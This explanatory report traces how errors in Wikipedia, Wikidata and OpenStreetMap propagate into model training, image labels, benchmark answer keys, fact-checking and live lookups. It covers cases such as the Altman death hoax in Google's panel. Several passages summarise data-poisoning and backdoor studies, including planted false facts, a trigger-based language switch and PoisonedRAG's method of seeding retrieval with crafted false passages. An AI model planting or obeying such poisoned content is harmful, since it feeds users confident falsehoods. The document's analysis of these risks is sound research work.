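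Graf and colleagues tested claims instead of triggers by training small models on text that included comments favoring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When the comments made up 0.001% of the tokens, they raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the favored company from 52.5% to 63.7%. That 11.2-point gap shrank to 2.3 points after the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. The 0.001% share was about half a million tokens, or thousands of short comments, far more than a single wrong infobox field would supply.

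When true and false versions of a fact both appear in training data, a model can learn both. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on altered facts, such as Paris as the capital of Germany. Of the facts the model had known before, it then gave only the correct answer for 12.2%, only the false answer for 29.1%, and both for 37.2%, depending on how the question was worded.

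*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports that small models trained on contradictory data did not filter out falsehoods that followed one consistent rule. A rule differs from an isolated fact, but the finding suggests that one error copied across many pages, such as a Wikidata value shown in many infoboxes, could do more harm than many unrelated mistakes.

None of these experiments reproduces the typical wiki error, a wrong value that appears once or a few times amid ordinary text. They show that bad data can affect a model even when it makes up a small share of the training data, but they do not measure how often a model learns an error of the typical kind.

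### Why a correction doesn't reach a trained model

A model does not use its wiki snapshot after training, so a corrected birth date reaches it only if a developer trains it on a newer copy. Even then, the old value may remain on other pages in the training data. The Wikipedia copy used for Olmo 3 was too old to include a correction made in April 2023, although the model came out more than two and a half years later.

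Wikimedia Enterprise offers a live stream of changes that developers can use to keep a stored collection of articles current. This helps with retrieval and with training future models, but it does not change what existing models have already learned.

More training doesn't necessarily remove a false fact either. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on 1,000 statements of a false capital for each of several countries. The models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of direct comparisons on average. In a related test, they continued training on text that did not mention the countries, and the number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. By contrast, Souly and colleagues found that clean training slowly weakened a planted behavior in which a trigger made the model switch from English to German, so persistence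 varies with what the model has learned.

Training on the true capitals did restore correct answers, but not always the ability to use them. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a game in which a model answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is among four named cities, and a fixed rule uses the answers to pick one of eight cities. The outcome depended on whether the false statements had replaced the true ones or appeared beside them:

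| After training on the true capitals | Prefers the true capital when asked directly | Picks the true capital in the game |
|---|---|---|
| False statements had replaced true ones | 96.4% to 100% | 10.8% |
| False statements had appeared beside true ones | 98.8% | 82.7% |

Random guessing would score 12.5%. Models that had never seen the false capitals scored 88.4% in the game after receiving the same correction as the first group. The study used only one model for this comparison, and the first group's false capitals were swapped among the countries, which may have made the damage worse. Still, a developer who asked only the direct question would have concluded that the problem was gone.

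Searching a model's answers for the exact false value can also miss a false claim the model has learned. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on Facebook posts that said police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people, and had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. After training, 15 of 36 answers included the claim of arson arrests, but only 7 of those gave the number 183, so a search for "183" would have missed the other eight.

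Rare facts with a single source are the most exposed to these errors. Thousands of other documents contradict an article that gives the wrong capital of France, but if the only article on a minor footballer gives the wrong birth date, the training data may not contain the correct one, much as in the experiment where false statements replaced the true ones. Few readers know enough to notice such an error, so it tends to last longer and is more likely to be in the snapshot.

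A model is less likely to learn an obscure error, because it may not memorize a date it sees only once. The training data may also omit the date entirely. Olmo 3's mix, for example, left out about a third of the available text from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. But each website that copies the footballer's date gives the model another chance to learn it, and those copies can stay online after Wikipedia's editors have fixed the original.

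## Crowd entries used as labels and as test answers

A training example usually has only one label, so no other label can offset a wrong one the way other pages can offset a wrong date in a model's training text. If a mapper tagged a gravel road as asphalt and a developer labels a photo of the road with that tag, training pushes the model toward answering "asphalt".

Answer keys have the same weakness. Suppose a test's 1,000 answers come from a crowd source, and 50 of them are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, while a model that has memorized the crowd source, errors included, scores 100%.

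### How map tags become captions

Models that connect pictures with language, such as OpenAI's CLIP, learn from images paired with captions. Satellite images rarely have captions. In *SkyScript*, Wang, Prabha and colleagues (2023) found that only 726,000 of the 2.3 billion captioned images in a web collection, or 0.03%, were taken from above. They made their own captions from OpenStreetMap instead.

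They picked 400,000 small squares of the Earth's surface at random and collected the mapped objects inside them. Then they searched the whole map for objects with rare tags, such as burial mounds. For each object, they cut a picture around its coordinates from public satellite and aerial images, in which one pixel covers 10 centimeters to 30 meters of ground.

Many tags describe things that aren't visible from above, such as a house number. A small statistical model therefore predicted whether each tag would be visible, and another predicted how sharp the image had to be, since a power pole, unlike a coastline, isn't visible at 10 meters per pixel. Software then turned the remaining tags into captions using fixed rules. The tag power=pole became "power pole", and a longer caption added that the pole was "surrounded by power minor line with cables of 3 and voltage of 16000". Voltage isn't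 visible in an image, so that part of the caption depends entirely on the mapper.

Finally, Wang and colleagues used CLIP to score how well each caption fit its picture and kept the better-scoring half, 2.6 million of the 5.2 million pairs.

A tag can become a false caption if the picture is newer than the tag. If a mapper tags a field as farmland and a builder later covers it with houses, a recent picture of the houses gets the caption "farmland". Filtering by CLIP score may remove this pair, since houses don't look much like a field. It is less likely to remove a picture of a newly paved road captioned "gravel road", because the word "road" still fits. If the picture is older than the tag, the caption may name a building that didn't exist yet.

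A misplaced object does less harm to a caption. A point that is 4 meters off on the map is 40 pixels off in the sharpest images, but the object is usually still in the picture, so the caption is still true.

Missing tags do damage that is harder to see. Weng, Pang and Xia (2025) explain in *Vision-Language Modeling Meets Remote Sensing* that this kind of training raises the similarity between each picture and its own caption, and lowers the picture's similarity to every other caption in the batch. If a picture shows a swimming pool that nobody has mapped, and another picture in the batch has the caption "swimming pool", training lowers the first picture's similarity to a caption that correctly describes it. Neither caption is false, so checking the captions wouldn't reveal the problem.

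Wang and colleagues checked 1,000 image-tag pairs by hand and found that 96.1% were accurate. At that rate, their dataset would contain about 100,000 wrong tags even if each picture had only one. The check did not cover missing tags, which are more common in developing countries.

They defend using uncurated tags on the grounds that CLIP itself learned from noisy web captions. The results give them some support, because a model trained on their captions beat the comparison models by an average of 6.2% in accuracy on seven tests of recognizing scenes from above. A model can still learn a lot from captions with a few percent of errors. Measuring how much the errors lowered accuracy would require training the same model on corrected captions.

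### When the map and the photo disagree

A label can be wrong even if the map is right. For *StreetSurfaceVis*, Kapp, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) collected 9,122 street-level photos, mostly from Germany, to train models to recognize road surfaces. The photos came from Mapillary, where people upload pictures from their trips.

The researchers needed enough examples of rare surfaces, such as asphalt in bad condition, which makes up 0.7% of the tagged road segments. At that rate, someone would have to look through 1,000 random photos to find seven. So software gave each photo the surface and smoothness tags of the nearest road in OpenStreetMap, if there was one within two meters. With these tags as a guide, finding seven took about 100 photos.

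Kapp and colleagues then compared the tags with their own judgments for 100 photos from each of 18 combinations of surface and quality. They agreed with the surface tag in 69% of photos. In 55% of those, they also agreed with the quality tag, so both tags matched their judgments in only about 38% of the sample.

Most of the wrong surface labels came from mixing up neighboring parts of a street. OpenStreetMap sometimes represents a roadway, cycle path and sidewalk with a single line, so a photo of a brick cycle path can get the label "asphalt" from the road beside it. GPS errors can have the same effect, and a road may have been resurfaced between the mapper's visit and the photo. Quality is also partly a matter of opinion. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the three people who labeled the photos scored 0.96 for surface but 0.74 for quality.

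The 69% is therefore not an accuracy rate for OpenStreetMap's tags. Surveyors who checked objects in person in Brno found that most tags were right. The German sample also included as many segments from rare classes as from common ones, which makes errors look more frequent than they are on a typical road. Asphalt accounts for 47% of tagged segments and sett, a paving of cut stone blocks, for about 3%. If 99% of the asphalt segments were labeled correctly and the other 1% were labeled "sett", the mislabeled segments would make up about 14% of everything labeled "sett".

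The map's surface tags were much more reliable when they matched the predictions of a model trained on photos the researchers had already labeled. In those cases, the surface was right 95% of the time. People still labeled every photo in the dataset, so a wrong tag wasted a little of their time but did not become a wrong label. The method favors places where mappers have been active, since only about half of Germany's road segments had a surface tag and 8.6% had a smoothness tag.

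### Which label errors do the most damage

Saif, Rahman and colleagues (November 2026), in *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors*, tested how different label errors affect model performance. They took ten datasets with good labels for every pixel, added controlled errors to the labels, trained models on the damaged labels and tested them on the good ones. They used nine image models, eight of them pretrained, and the analysis includes 10,017 training runs.

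To compare the types of error fairly, they adjusted each one until it damaged the labels by the same amount. Their measure divides the area where the damaged and correct labels overlap by the total area that either one covers, then averages the results over the classes. For example, if a label for a 100-square-meter roof is the right size but covers only 80 square meters of it, the overlap is 80, the total area is 120 and the result is 0.67. In the main comparison, every type of error lowered the labels' score to about 0.70.

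| Type of error | Typical cause | Datasets where it cost the most (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse labels | Labels from a less detailed map | 4 |
| Omission | Mappers missed objects | 3 |
| Loose boundaries | Careless outlines | 2 |
| Shift | Map and image don't line up | 0 |

Random shifts reduced accuracy the least on all nine datasets that had all four types of error. The average loss across the four types ranged from 2.3 points on a land-cover dataset to 15.4 points on a dataset of burned areas. On the building-outline dataset, models lost 11.8 points from a score of 84.2, and omission was the most harmful error. This is a problem for anyone who trains on OpenStreetMap's buildings, because the map positions buildings well but leaves many out.

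A simplified calculation shows why omissions are so harmful. Shifts in random directions partly cancel out, because one label is too far west and the next too far east, and the middle of a roof usually keeps the right label. Omissions all push the same way. If mappers missed a share m of the houses that look alike, a model that learns the labels perfectly gives each such house a probability of

1 − m

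of being a house. With a cutoff of one half, the model finds all of these houses when m is 0.4 and none of them when m is 0.6. OpenStreetMap had 24% of the buildings in the average urban center in 2023, so m would be 0.76 for a developer who treated every blank area as empty. Real models behave less neatly, partly because mapped and unmapped houses often look different.

Cancellation may not be the whole explanation. Saif and colleagues also tried shifts that didn't average to zero, and shift was still the least harmful error. But they cite an earlier study that ranked shift as the most harmful. That study set the size of each error directly instead of matching the overall damage, and it trained its models from scratch.

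The researchers also trained models on real imperfect labels, such as a coarse national land-cover map, for five datasets. In four of the five, the real labels reduced performance more than the simulated coarse ones. For land cover around the Chesapeake Bay, performance fell 21.4 points with real labels and 12.1 with simulated ones. But the real labels were also of lower quality, scoring 0.57 on the measure of overlap, and the difference nearly disappeared when the two kinds of labels were equally good.

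None of these real labels came from OpenStreetMap, and the simulations left out changes over time, wrong categories and objects that don't exist. Developers therefore can't use the benchmark to estimate how much harm outdated entries, wrong tags or fake parks added by vandals would cause.

Two training methods designed to tolerate bad labels made no clear difference. Cleaning the labels helped more for burned areas, where training on a random quarter of the images, with clean labels, scored 14.4 points higher than training on the full set with coarse labels. When the label errors were milder, training on the full set scored higher.

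Saif and colleagues also warn that models partly reproduce the labels they learned from, so developers should not test them against those labels or others from the same source.

### An audit of a Wikidata answer key

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of what can go wrong with an answer key. The paper estimates the undisclosed sizes of AI models by testing how many obscure facts they can recall, such as the founding year of a minor university. It uses such facts because a model has to store them, whereas it can work out the answer to a math problem. The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty, and 557 of them take their answers from Wikidata.

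Six existing models determine the levels. A question goes into level 7, the hardest, if none of the six gives the answer in the key.

After a first round of testing, Li audited the Wikidata questions in the three hardest levels. The paper says there were 557 of these, but that is the total for all levels, and its own breakdown lists 341 in the top three. The audit sorted the faults into five classes:

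| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Wikidata is wrong | It dated Makran Medical College to 2015, but Wikipedia said 2017 |
| The test's software read the wrong date | It dated the George Eastman Museum to 1905, although Wikidata correctly had 1947 |
| The question is ambiguous | "In what year was Putnam founded?" could refer to a town or a county |
| The answer is politically disputed | Wikidata placed Loaita Cay in Vietnam, but China and the Philippines also claim it |
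| Several answers are right | The Cinémathèque de Tanger had three founders |

Ambiguity was the most common fault. Dozens of paintings are called "Madonna and Child", and a question about "Norwich" could be about the town in Vermont or the better-known English city. Of the 119 changes Li made, 64 added a detail to the question, such as the country, 51 replaced the question, and 4 corrected a fact.

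Some of Wikidata's own errors were out-of-date entries, including the headquarters of Roku and of Vista Outdoor, which had moved from Clearfield to Anoka. Other entries used a field differently from the test. Wikidata gave the "creator" of Giacometti's sculpture *L'Homme qui marche I* as the foundry that cast it. It also listed a place in Thailand as being named after itself. Other values were simply wrong, such as a screenplay credit for the film *Lady Snowblood* that went to the illustrator of the original manga.

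Li also checked new candidate questions against Wikipedia and other web sources, and reported how often each kind of fact passed:

| Kind of fact | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| Where a river ends | 100% |
| Founding year | about 95% |
| Country of a cape, island, lake or mountain | 75% to 100% |
| Director of a film | 67% to 100% |
| Founder of an organization | 75% |
| Creator of a sculpture or painting | about 70% |
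| Screenwriter | 50% |
| Headquarters | 25% |

The order makes sense, because companies move more often than rivers do. But the percentages are rough, because they come from about 120 manual checks, or around 12 for each kind of fact if Li spread them evenly. With 12 checks, a pass rate of 25% is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 57%, and a perfect result with one as low as 74%.

The test results reflect the questions more than Wikidata's accuracy. Most failures on founding years occurred because the test's software picked the wrong date field. Film questions failed mainly because several films shared a title, and questions about disputed islands failed because Wikidata had to choose one country. When Wikidata disagreed with Wikipedia, the check often used one crowdsourced site to correct another.

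The focus on obscure questions exaggerates the error rate further. A question looks hard when good models don't give the listed answer, either because the fact is obscure or because the key is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers in a key are wrong, and the models know 90% of the facts. They will be marked wrong on 95 of the 950 questions with correct answers and on all 50 of the others. Questions with wrong answers make up 5% of the test but 34% of the questions that look hard. Li saw this happen on a small scale when every question with a corrected answer dropped from level 7 to level 5, because some of the models had been right.

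This effect grows as models improve. If the models in the example gave the true answer for 99% of the facts, wrong answers in the key would account for about 84% of their apparent failures.

### Stale and mismatched answer keys

*Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) describes similar problems in question sets based on knowledge graphs. In WebQSP, the answer to "Who is the president of Peru now?" is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, so a model that names the current president loses a point. A question in another set is which American actress is known for a film she starred in. Many actresses fit that description, but the only accepted answer is Lindsay Lohan.

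An answer key can also produce misleading scores if it comes from a different source than the one the model is supposed to consult. InfoSeek, a test in which models answer questions about pictures, takes its answers from Wikidata but gives models Wikipedia's text to search. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) describes a question about the elevation of the Wright Brothers National Memorial. The expected answer is 10 feet, but the Wikipedia article doesn't mention the elevation. A model that finds the right article and reads it correctly will still fail the question unless it has memorized the figure from Wikidata.

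Developers can remove some stale answers automatically. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) built questions from a 2015 copy of Wikidata and dropped any that relied on a statement missing from the current version. Developers can repeat this whenever a new copy comes out. But the filter only catches a stale answer if someone has updated Wikidata. If a company has moved and nobody has changed its entry, both copies give the old city and the question stays in the test.

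### Wikipedia as the standard of truth

Question sets like these suit short answers. To grade longer text, such as a biography written by a model, researchers often break it into single claims and check each one against Wikipedia. *FActScore* (2023) introduced a well-known version of this method, in which the score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.

A claim can be labeled "supported" and still be false. *FActScore* includes a category of cases in which Wikipedia was inconsistent and wrong. One article indicated that a person had won a single award for the film *Kick*, but also said that they had won several, citing a news story that didn't support this. If a model repeated the false claim, it could be labeled "supported" based on the article.

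More often, the problem is that Wikipedia omits a true fact. Human graders sometimes treated a claim, such as an actor's role in a particular film, as false because Wikipedia would probably have mentioned it if it were true. This is reasonable for a star with a long article, but much less so for a minor actor whose article has three sentences. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), which studies how to train models to be more accurate and uses Wikipedia pages as its standard, acknowledges that correct claims can count as unsupported. If developers train on such scores, they reward a model for leaving out true facts that Wikipedia lacks.

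Using English Wikipedia for every language adds another bias. *Multi-FAct* (2024) treats it as the most authoritative source when grading text in several languages, while noting its Western slant. Combining several language editions doesn't solve the problem, because the study had no way to handle contradictions between them.

Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, checked claims against a broader set of sources. For each of 10,000 subjects, they collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. The article supplied an average of 16.8 facts per subject, and short excerpts from the web pages supplied 93.7. Many of the web facts probably repeat one another, but a check against Wikipedia alone would probably still reject many true claims.

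The web pages are not fully independent, since 21% of them came from Wikipedia or Wikidata and others may have copied from them. If the sources conflict, the grading model must mark the claim undecided, which is more honest than picking a side. But the accuracy score counts only supported claims, so the model being tested gets no credit for a correct claim when sources conflict.

Grading probably adds more error than Wikipedia's mistakes do. The grader agreed with people on 80% of a small sample. When Giordano and Razniewski gave it facts directly from the Wikipedia articles, it accepted only 91.5% of them, even though the articles were among its sources. By comparison, about 3.3% of facts in the English Wikipedia contradict something else in it. For now, a low score is more likely to reflect missing evidence or a grading mistake than a false statement in Wikipedia. That could change as graders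 improve and models' scores approach the limit.

### Errors that cancel out in a test

People often reply that a few bad answers don't matter if they hurt every model equally. Li's results support this for ambiguous questions. An automatic check later flagged 89 of the 1,400 questions, nearly all because people or places shared a name. Removing them changed the estimated sizes of the leading models by less than 5%.

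The reply fails if some models have learned the errors in the key. Let e be the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key, a the share of the other questions that a model answers correctly, and c the share of the wrongly keyed questions on which it gives the same wrong answer as the key. Its score is

a(1 − e) + ce

If c is close to zero for every model, they all lose the same proportion of their scores, and their ranking stays the same. But c can be high for a model that learned from the same crowd source, or from an old copy of it. In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 answers in the key are wrong:

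| | Model with current facts | Model that learned the source's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers where the key is right | 810 | 783 |
| Answers that match the key where it is wrong | 0 | 50 |
| True answers where the key is wrong | 90 | 40 |
| Score on the test | 81.0% | 83.3% |
| Share of answers that are true | 90.0% | 82.3% |

The less accurate model scores higher. Adding more questions from the same source wouldn't help, because e and c would stay the same. In the extreme case of headquarters, if three quarters of Wikidata's entries for a group of companies were out of date, a model that gave every company's current headquarters would score 25%.

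Comparing models' answers can reveal some of these errors. When two models from different companies both missed one of Li's obscure questions, they gave the same wrong answer only about 2% of the time on average. If several unrelated models agree on an answer that isn't in the key, a person should check the key. The models may still all be wrong, because they can learn the same mistake from the same Wikipedia article.

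## How live lookups repeat a bad edit

A correction should reach users sooner through live lookups than through training, because the next lookup can return the new value. But many systems use a stored copy of the crowdsourced data, which can stay wrong after volunteers have fixed the original.

### Three ways to look something up

Google's knowledge graph is one such copy. Google said in a 2020 blog post that the graph held more than 500 billion facts about five billion people, places and things. Besides Wikipedia, it draws on hundreds of sources, including licensed data on music, sports and television. When someone searches for a famous person, software selects facts from the graph and shows them in a box called a knowledge panel, with fields such as "Born" and "Died". Google's *About knowledge panels* says that panels update automatically as information on the web changes, but not how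 often.

The second method is web search, in which a language model writes an answer, usually with links, from the text of several pages that a search engine has found. Unless the program opens a page itself, the model reads the text as it was when the search engine last visited. Search engines visit some pages many times a day and others much less often, so one answer can combine text from this morning with text from last month.

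The third method is to query a database directly. Wikidata has a public query service that usually reflects edits within minutes. To find out when the writer Douglas Adams died, a program requests the value of property P570 (date of death) on item Q42 (Adams). The service returns the date, and the language model puts it into a sentence. A model that guesses the item number can retrieve someone else's date of death.

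Wikimedia Deutschland, the German organization that develops Wikidata's software, released a vector database in 2025 to help AI developers find the right items. It represents the text of each item as a vector, a long list of numbers, so that items with similar meanings have similar vectors. A program can search for "author of a comic novel about hitchhiking through space" and find Adams without his item number. AI applications can also connect to the database through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools.

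Vector search makes Wikidata easier to use, but it doesn't check whether the statements are true. A program that finds an item this way and then retrieves the current statement from Wikidata picks up any recent correction or vandalism. If the program instead answers from text stored with the vectors, it uses whatever the item contained when someone built the database.

### Sam Altman's false death

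The false report of Altman's death shows how long a stored copy can outlast the edit behind it. tbreak gives most of the times below, based on Wikipedia's edit history and a screenshot:

| August 12, 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:47 | An editor rewrites Altman's Wikipedia biography to claim that he had been assassinated in Seattle that day |
| 10:29 | A volunteer reverts the edit |
| 12:36 | Someone posts a screenshot of Google's knowledge panel with a date of death |
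| 12:39 | A second account adds the date to Wikipedia again, and an editor removes it within minutes |
| By 20:19 | Google has announced that the date no longer appears |

The first edit changed the biography to the past tense and, according to onyxdigital in *The correction runs on a different clock*, put a date of death in the infobox. Wikipedia's software flagged the edit as a possible unsourced addition to a living person's biography, but a flag doesn't stop an edit from going live.

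Reports give the edit's duration as 41, 42 or 43 minutes. These figures are compatible because the times above omit seconds. An edit made at 09:47 and reverted at 10:29 could have lasted anywhere from just over 41 minutes to just under 43.

Someone posted the screenshot more than two hours after the revert. Unless the screenshot was already old, Google's panel still showed the error long after Wikipedia had been corrected. The second edit came three minutes after the post, so it can't have caused the error in the screenshot, though it might have prolonged it.

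Nobody outside Google knows exactly when the panel changed back. *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead* (McNeal, 2026) quoted Google's announcement at 20:19 UTC, so the change happened by then. If the screenshot was recent, the false date disappeared between about two and ten hours after the revert. Nobody knows when the false date first appeared either, so there is no way to calculate how long the panel was wrong.

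Google said on X that the error "was not a manual change by Google" and that vandalism of public sources "can affect the information that appears in Search". The Wikimedia Foundation said that volunteers had "swiftly reverted" the edits within 1 to 43 minutes. Both statements fit the timeline, but the foundation's figures cover only Wikipedia and don't measure how long people saw the false date on Google.

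The false date came from the knowledge graph, not from an AI Overview written by a language model, according to tbreak, which cited a reconstruction by Search Engine Watch. The same panel still described Altman, in the present tense, as the chief executive of OpenAI. A model summarizing the vandalized article might have flagged the conflict or reported the death as fact, but this case doesn't show which it would have done.

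Some records of the incident blur this distinction. OECD's *Google AI System Displays False Death Report of OpenAI CEO*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, lists the system's task as "content generation". A count of generative AI errors based on that label would wrongly include this one. The distinction may also become harder to draw, because some panels now contain both kinds of text. In *CONFIRMED*, Wikify found AI-written overviews in the panels of actors and other artists. The overview for the actress Patricia Arquette cited Wikipedia, Britannica and a profile that ChatGPT had written.

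onyxdigital found no evidence that a language model had repeated the claim about Altman after the revert. The author also investigated a report that vandals had done the same thing to another AI executive's article the next day. Six months of that article's edit history contained no false death, and the report seemed to come from a single outlet that had put both names in one headline. If Google did show a false date for the second executive, an edit to that person's Wikipedia article did not cause it.

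Before Altman, Google showed a date of death for the rapper Eminem, who was also alive. PhoneArena's *Last weekend Google spread the date that Eminem died* describes a panel that listed him as having died in Madison, Wisconsin, at the age of 51. That error also came from a hoax on Wikipedia.

### "Nazism" and the California Republican Party

On May 31, 2018, less than a week before California's primary election, Vice News reported that Google's panel for the state's Republican Party listed "Nazism" among its ideologies. The label was a link, and Quartz noted that someone who searched for "California Republicans" was one click away from search results for "Nazism".

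Google removed the label that day, after Vice News asked about it. Quartz found that the ideology field had disappeared from the Republicans' panel, while the Democrats' panel still had one. Google told Engadget (*Google search showed ‘Nazism’ as a California Republican Party ideology*, 2018) that the error would have disappeared automatically once its systems processed Wikipedia's correction, and that staff had sped this up. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2018), the company said it regretted that the vandalism had briefly appeared in search.

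Reports disagree about which edit Google copied. Poynter (2018) describes one made at around 7:40 UTC on May 31, which an editor removed within a minute, and suggests that Google happened to copy the page during that minute. But an Associated Press report carried by NDTV says that an anonymous user had already added "Nazism" on May 24, and that it stayed up for a week. The AP report also describes a second edit, on the afternoon of May 31, that lasted one minute.

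The earlier edit is much more likely to be the cause. A week has 10,080 minutes, so a copy made at a random moment is about 10,000 times as likely to include an edit that lasts a week as one that lasts a minute. Vice News also reported that the label was on Google on Thursday morning. If the Associated Press has the time right, the second edit came too late to explain the label.

The Wikimedia Foundation told Engadget that the vandalism "was not visible to Wikipedia readers in the text of the article". This may help explain why it lasted so long, since readers can't report a false value they don't see. Software that reads an article's underlying code can still copy such a value.

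Google also told Poynter that more than 99.9% of the Wikipedia edits that show up in knowledge panels aren't vandalism. Most edits were honest to begin with, so this figure doesn't measure the share of vandalism that Google stops.

Poynter quotes a Wikimedia estimate that about 2.5% of daily edits are vandalism, which would be 2,500 of every 100,000 edits. If all 97,500 honest edits reached Google's panels along with 97 of the bad ones, more than 99.9% of the edits in the panels would be honest, but about 4% of the vandalism would have got through. Google would not have caught all of the other 96% itself, because Wikipedia's volunteers would have reverted many of those edits before Google copied them.

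Google has said little about how its filters work. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2020), Danny Sullivan, who spoke for the company on search, wrote in 2020 that it did "a variety of things" to watch for vandalism on Wikipedia and that he couldn't be much more specific. So outsiders can't tell whether the filters missed the edits in these cases or never checked those fields.

### How often to refresh a copy

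A system that rarely refreshes its copy of the data will miss most short-lived edits, but it will keep any it does pick up for longer than a system that refreshes often.

These two effects cancel out in a simple model. Suppose a system copies a page at regular intervals of length R, without checking it, and a vandal's edit lasts for a time L that is shorter than R. As with snapshots for training, the chance of catching the edit is L / R if its timing is random. The copy then stays wrong until the next refresh, so the average time it is wrong, counting the edits it misses as zero, is

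(L / R) × R = L

For an edit that lasts 42 minutes, like the one about Altman, the model gives these results:

| Time between refreshes | Chance of copying the edit | How long the copy is wrong if it does | Average over all such edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 100% | 40 or 50 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 6 hours | 12% | 6 hours | 42 minutes |
| 1 day | 2.9% | 1 day | 42 minutes |
| 30 days | 0.1% | 30 days | 42 minutes |

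In this model, a slower schedule therefore produces fewer but longer errors, and the average total time users are exposed to vandalism stays the same. It also delays true updates. If a company appoints a new chief executive at a random moment, a copy refreshed daily will list the old one for 12 hours on average, and a copy refreshed monthly will do so for 15 days.

Checking copied data against its source before showing it can catch a bad edit. A system that held each new edit for a day and then checked whether it was still on Wikipedia would have rejected the claim about Altman. A system that only refreshed once a day could still show a bad edit, because it would copy whatever the page contained at that moment. Holding the data doesn't help if nobody compares it with the live source, as happened with the slur on Mapbox's map.

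Real systems are more complicated than this model. Google may check popular pages more often, or react to individual edits instead of following a schedule. If it did check at a fixed interval, the two-hour gap between the revert and the screenshot would suggest that the interval was at least 127 minutes, again assuming the screenshot was recent. The chance of copying the false death would then have been at most 42 / 127, or 33%. A system that picked up new claims quickly but processed deletions slowly could have produced the same delay with a much higher chance of copying the edit.

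Complaints also get some errors fixed sooner. In both the Altman and the California cases, Google acted the day people publicized the problem. Anyone can report an error through a feedback link on the panel, and the person or organization it describes can apply to be verified and suggest changes. Google also removes some false information by hand, giving priority to public-interest topics and cases that risk serious and immediate harm.

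These measures favor people who already get attention. onyxdigital contrasts Altman, whose falsely reported death was world news within hours, with an ordinary person who might learn of the same error only when a relative called or a bank refused a transaction. For that person, the automatic refresh may be the only thing that ever corrects the copy.

Copies can also come from different services, each with its own delay. According to onyxdigital, the false claim about John Seigenthaler stayed on Answers.com and Reference.com for three weeks after Wikipedia removed it in 2005. Anyone comparing the two sites during those weeks would have found that they agreed.

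### Fiction that nobody will revert

Refreshing a copy can correct an error only if someone corrects the source. In December 2024, the journalist Jason Schreier searched for a sequel to the Disney film *Encanto* and found an AI Overview about one that didn't exist. Willison (2024), in *Google search hallucinates Encanto 2*, repeated the search and got a similar answer. The overview gave the title *Encanto 2: A New Generation* and a plot about an older Mirabel and her grandson. It described the film as "scheduled for release" on August 25, 2024, which had passed four months earlier.

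Willison traced the details to Idea Wiki, a site where fans write up sequels and series they have imagined. The false release date came from the infobox on the wiki's page about the film. The site has a notice explaining that it contains fan-created ideas, but the part of the overview that Google showed first did not mention this.

The overview also mixed the invented film with facts about real people. It named Jared Bush and Byron Howard, who directed the original, as the directors of the sequel, and quoted Bush as saying that he would love to return to the story. The quote came from a thin article about the chances of a sequel. A reader could easily mistake Bush's wish to make the film for confirmation that a studio had scheduled it.

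Idea Wiki's page was a legitimate entry on a site for fiction, not vandalism, so its editors had nothing to revert. More frequent refreshes would have returned the same text.

Schreier wrote that Google's AI had "just completely made this up". Other people objected to Willison calling this a "hallucination", because the model had summarized the text it received. Willison accepted that it was not a classic hallucination, in which a model invents something from what it learned in training, but argued that the whole system was still at fault for giving the model an unsuitable source. He suggested that Google could recognize common searches for nonexistent sequels and take extra care with them.

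Similar errors still occurred in 2026. Harrison Dupré, in *Google’s AI Overviews Feature Is Telling Users That SCP Horror Fiction Entities*, reported at least 20 AI Overviews that presented entries from the SCP Foundation, a collaborative horror-fiction site, as fact. One described a human head that crawls along the seafloor like a crab, and cited DNA and dental records as proof of its identity. The site carries a prominent disclaimer, but its stories imitate official files, with catalog numbers, test logs and containment procedures. This format would be especially likely to mislead a model that treats an official style as a sign of reliability.

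In another SCP story, a toaster makes anyone who discusses it refer to it in the first person. The AI Overview about it began, "Hello, I am SCP-426", following the story's style as well as its content. Most people who search for an SCP catalog number probably know the stories already, so the 20 cases don't show how often readers were deceived. They also don't give an error rate, because the report doesn't say how many searches produced correct answers.

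AI answers can also combine true and false information from several sources. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI answer tool produced a claim that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. According to onyxdigital, the tool had merged a hoax on Reddit, a fake local news site and a true report of a rabies death in Ohio. Correcting any one of these pages would have left the others in place.

### Experiments with false passages

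Such incidents show that false text can reach an answer. To measure how often a model repeats the false text it finds, researchers put false passages into a retrieval system and compare its answers with the correct ones.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added false passages to collections that a language model drew on to answer questions, including one of about 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia. For each question, they chose a false answer and had a language model write five passages supporting it. For example, they chose Tim Cook, then the chief executive of Apple, as the false answer to who runs OpenAI. They began each passage with the question itself so that the search software would rank it highly. With these five passages added to the Wikipedia collection, Google's PaLM 2 gave the false answer 97% of the time.

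This is close to a worst case. The system gave the model only the five best-matching passages, so the planted ones could crowd out every true one. A vandal who changes one Wikipedia article normally produces one false passage, and other pages may contradict it. But the vandal doesn't have to trick the search software, because Altman's biography is already an obvious result for a question about Altman.

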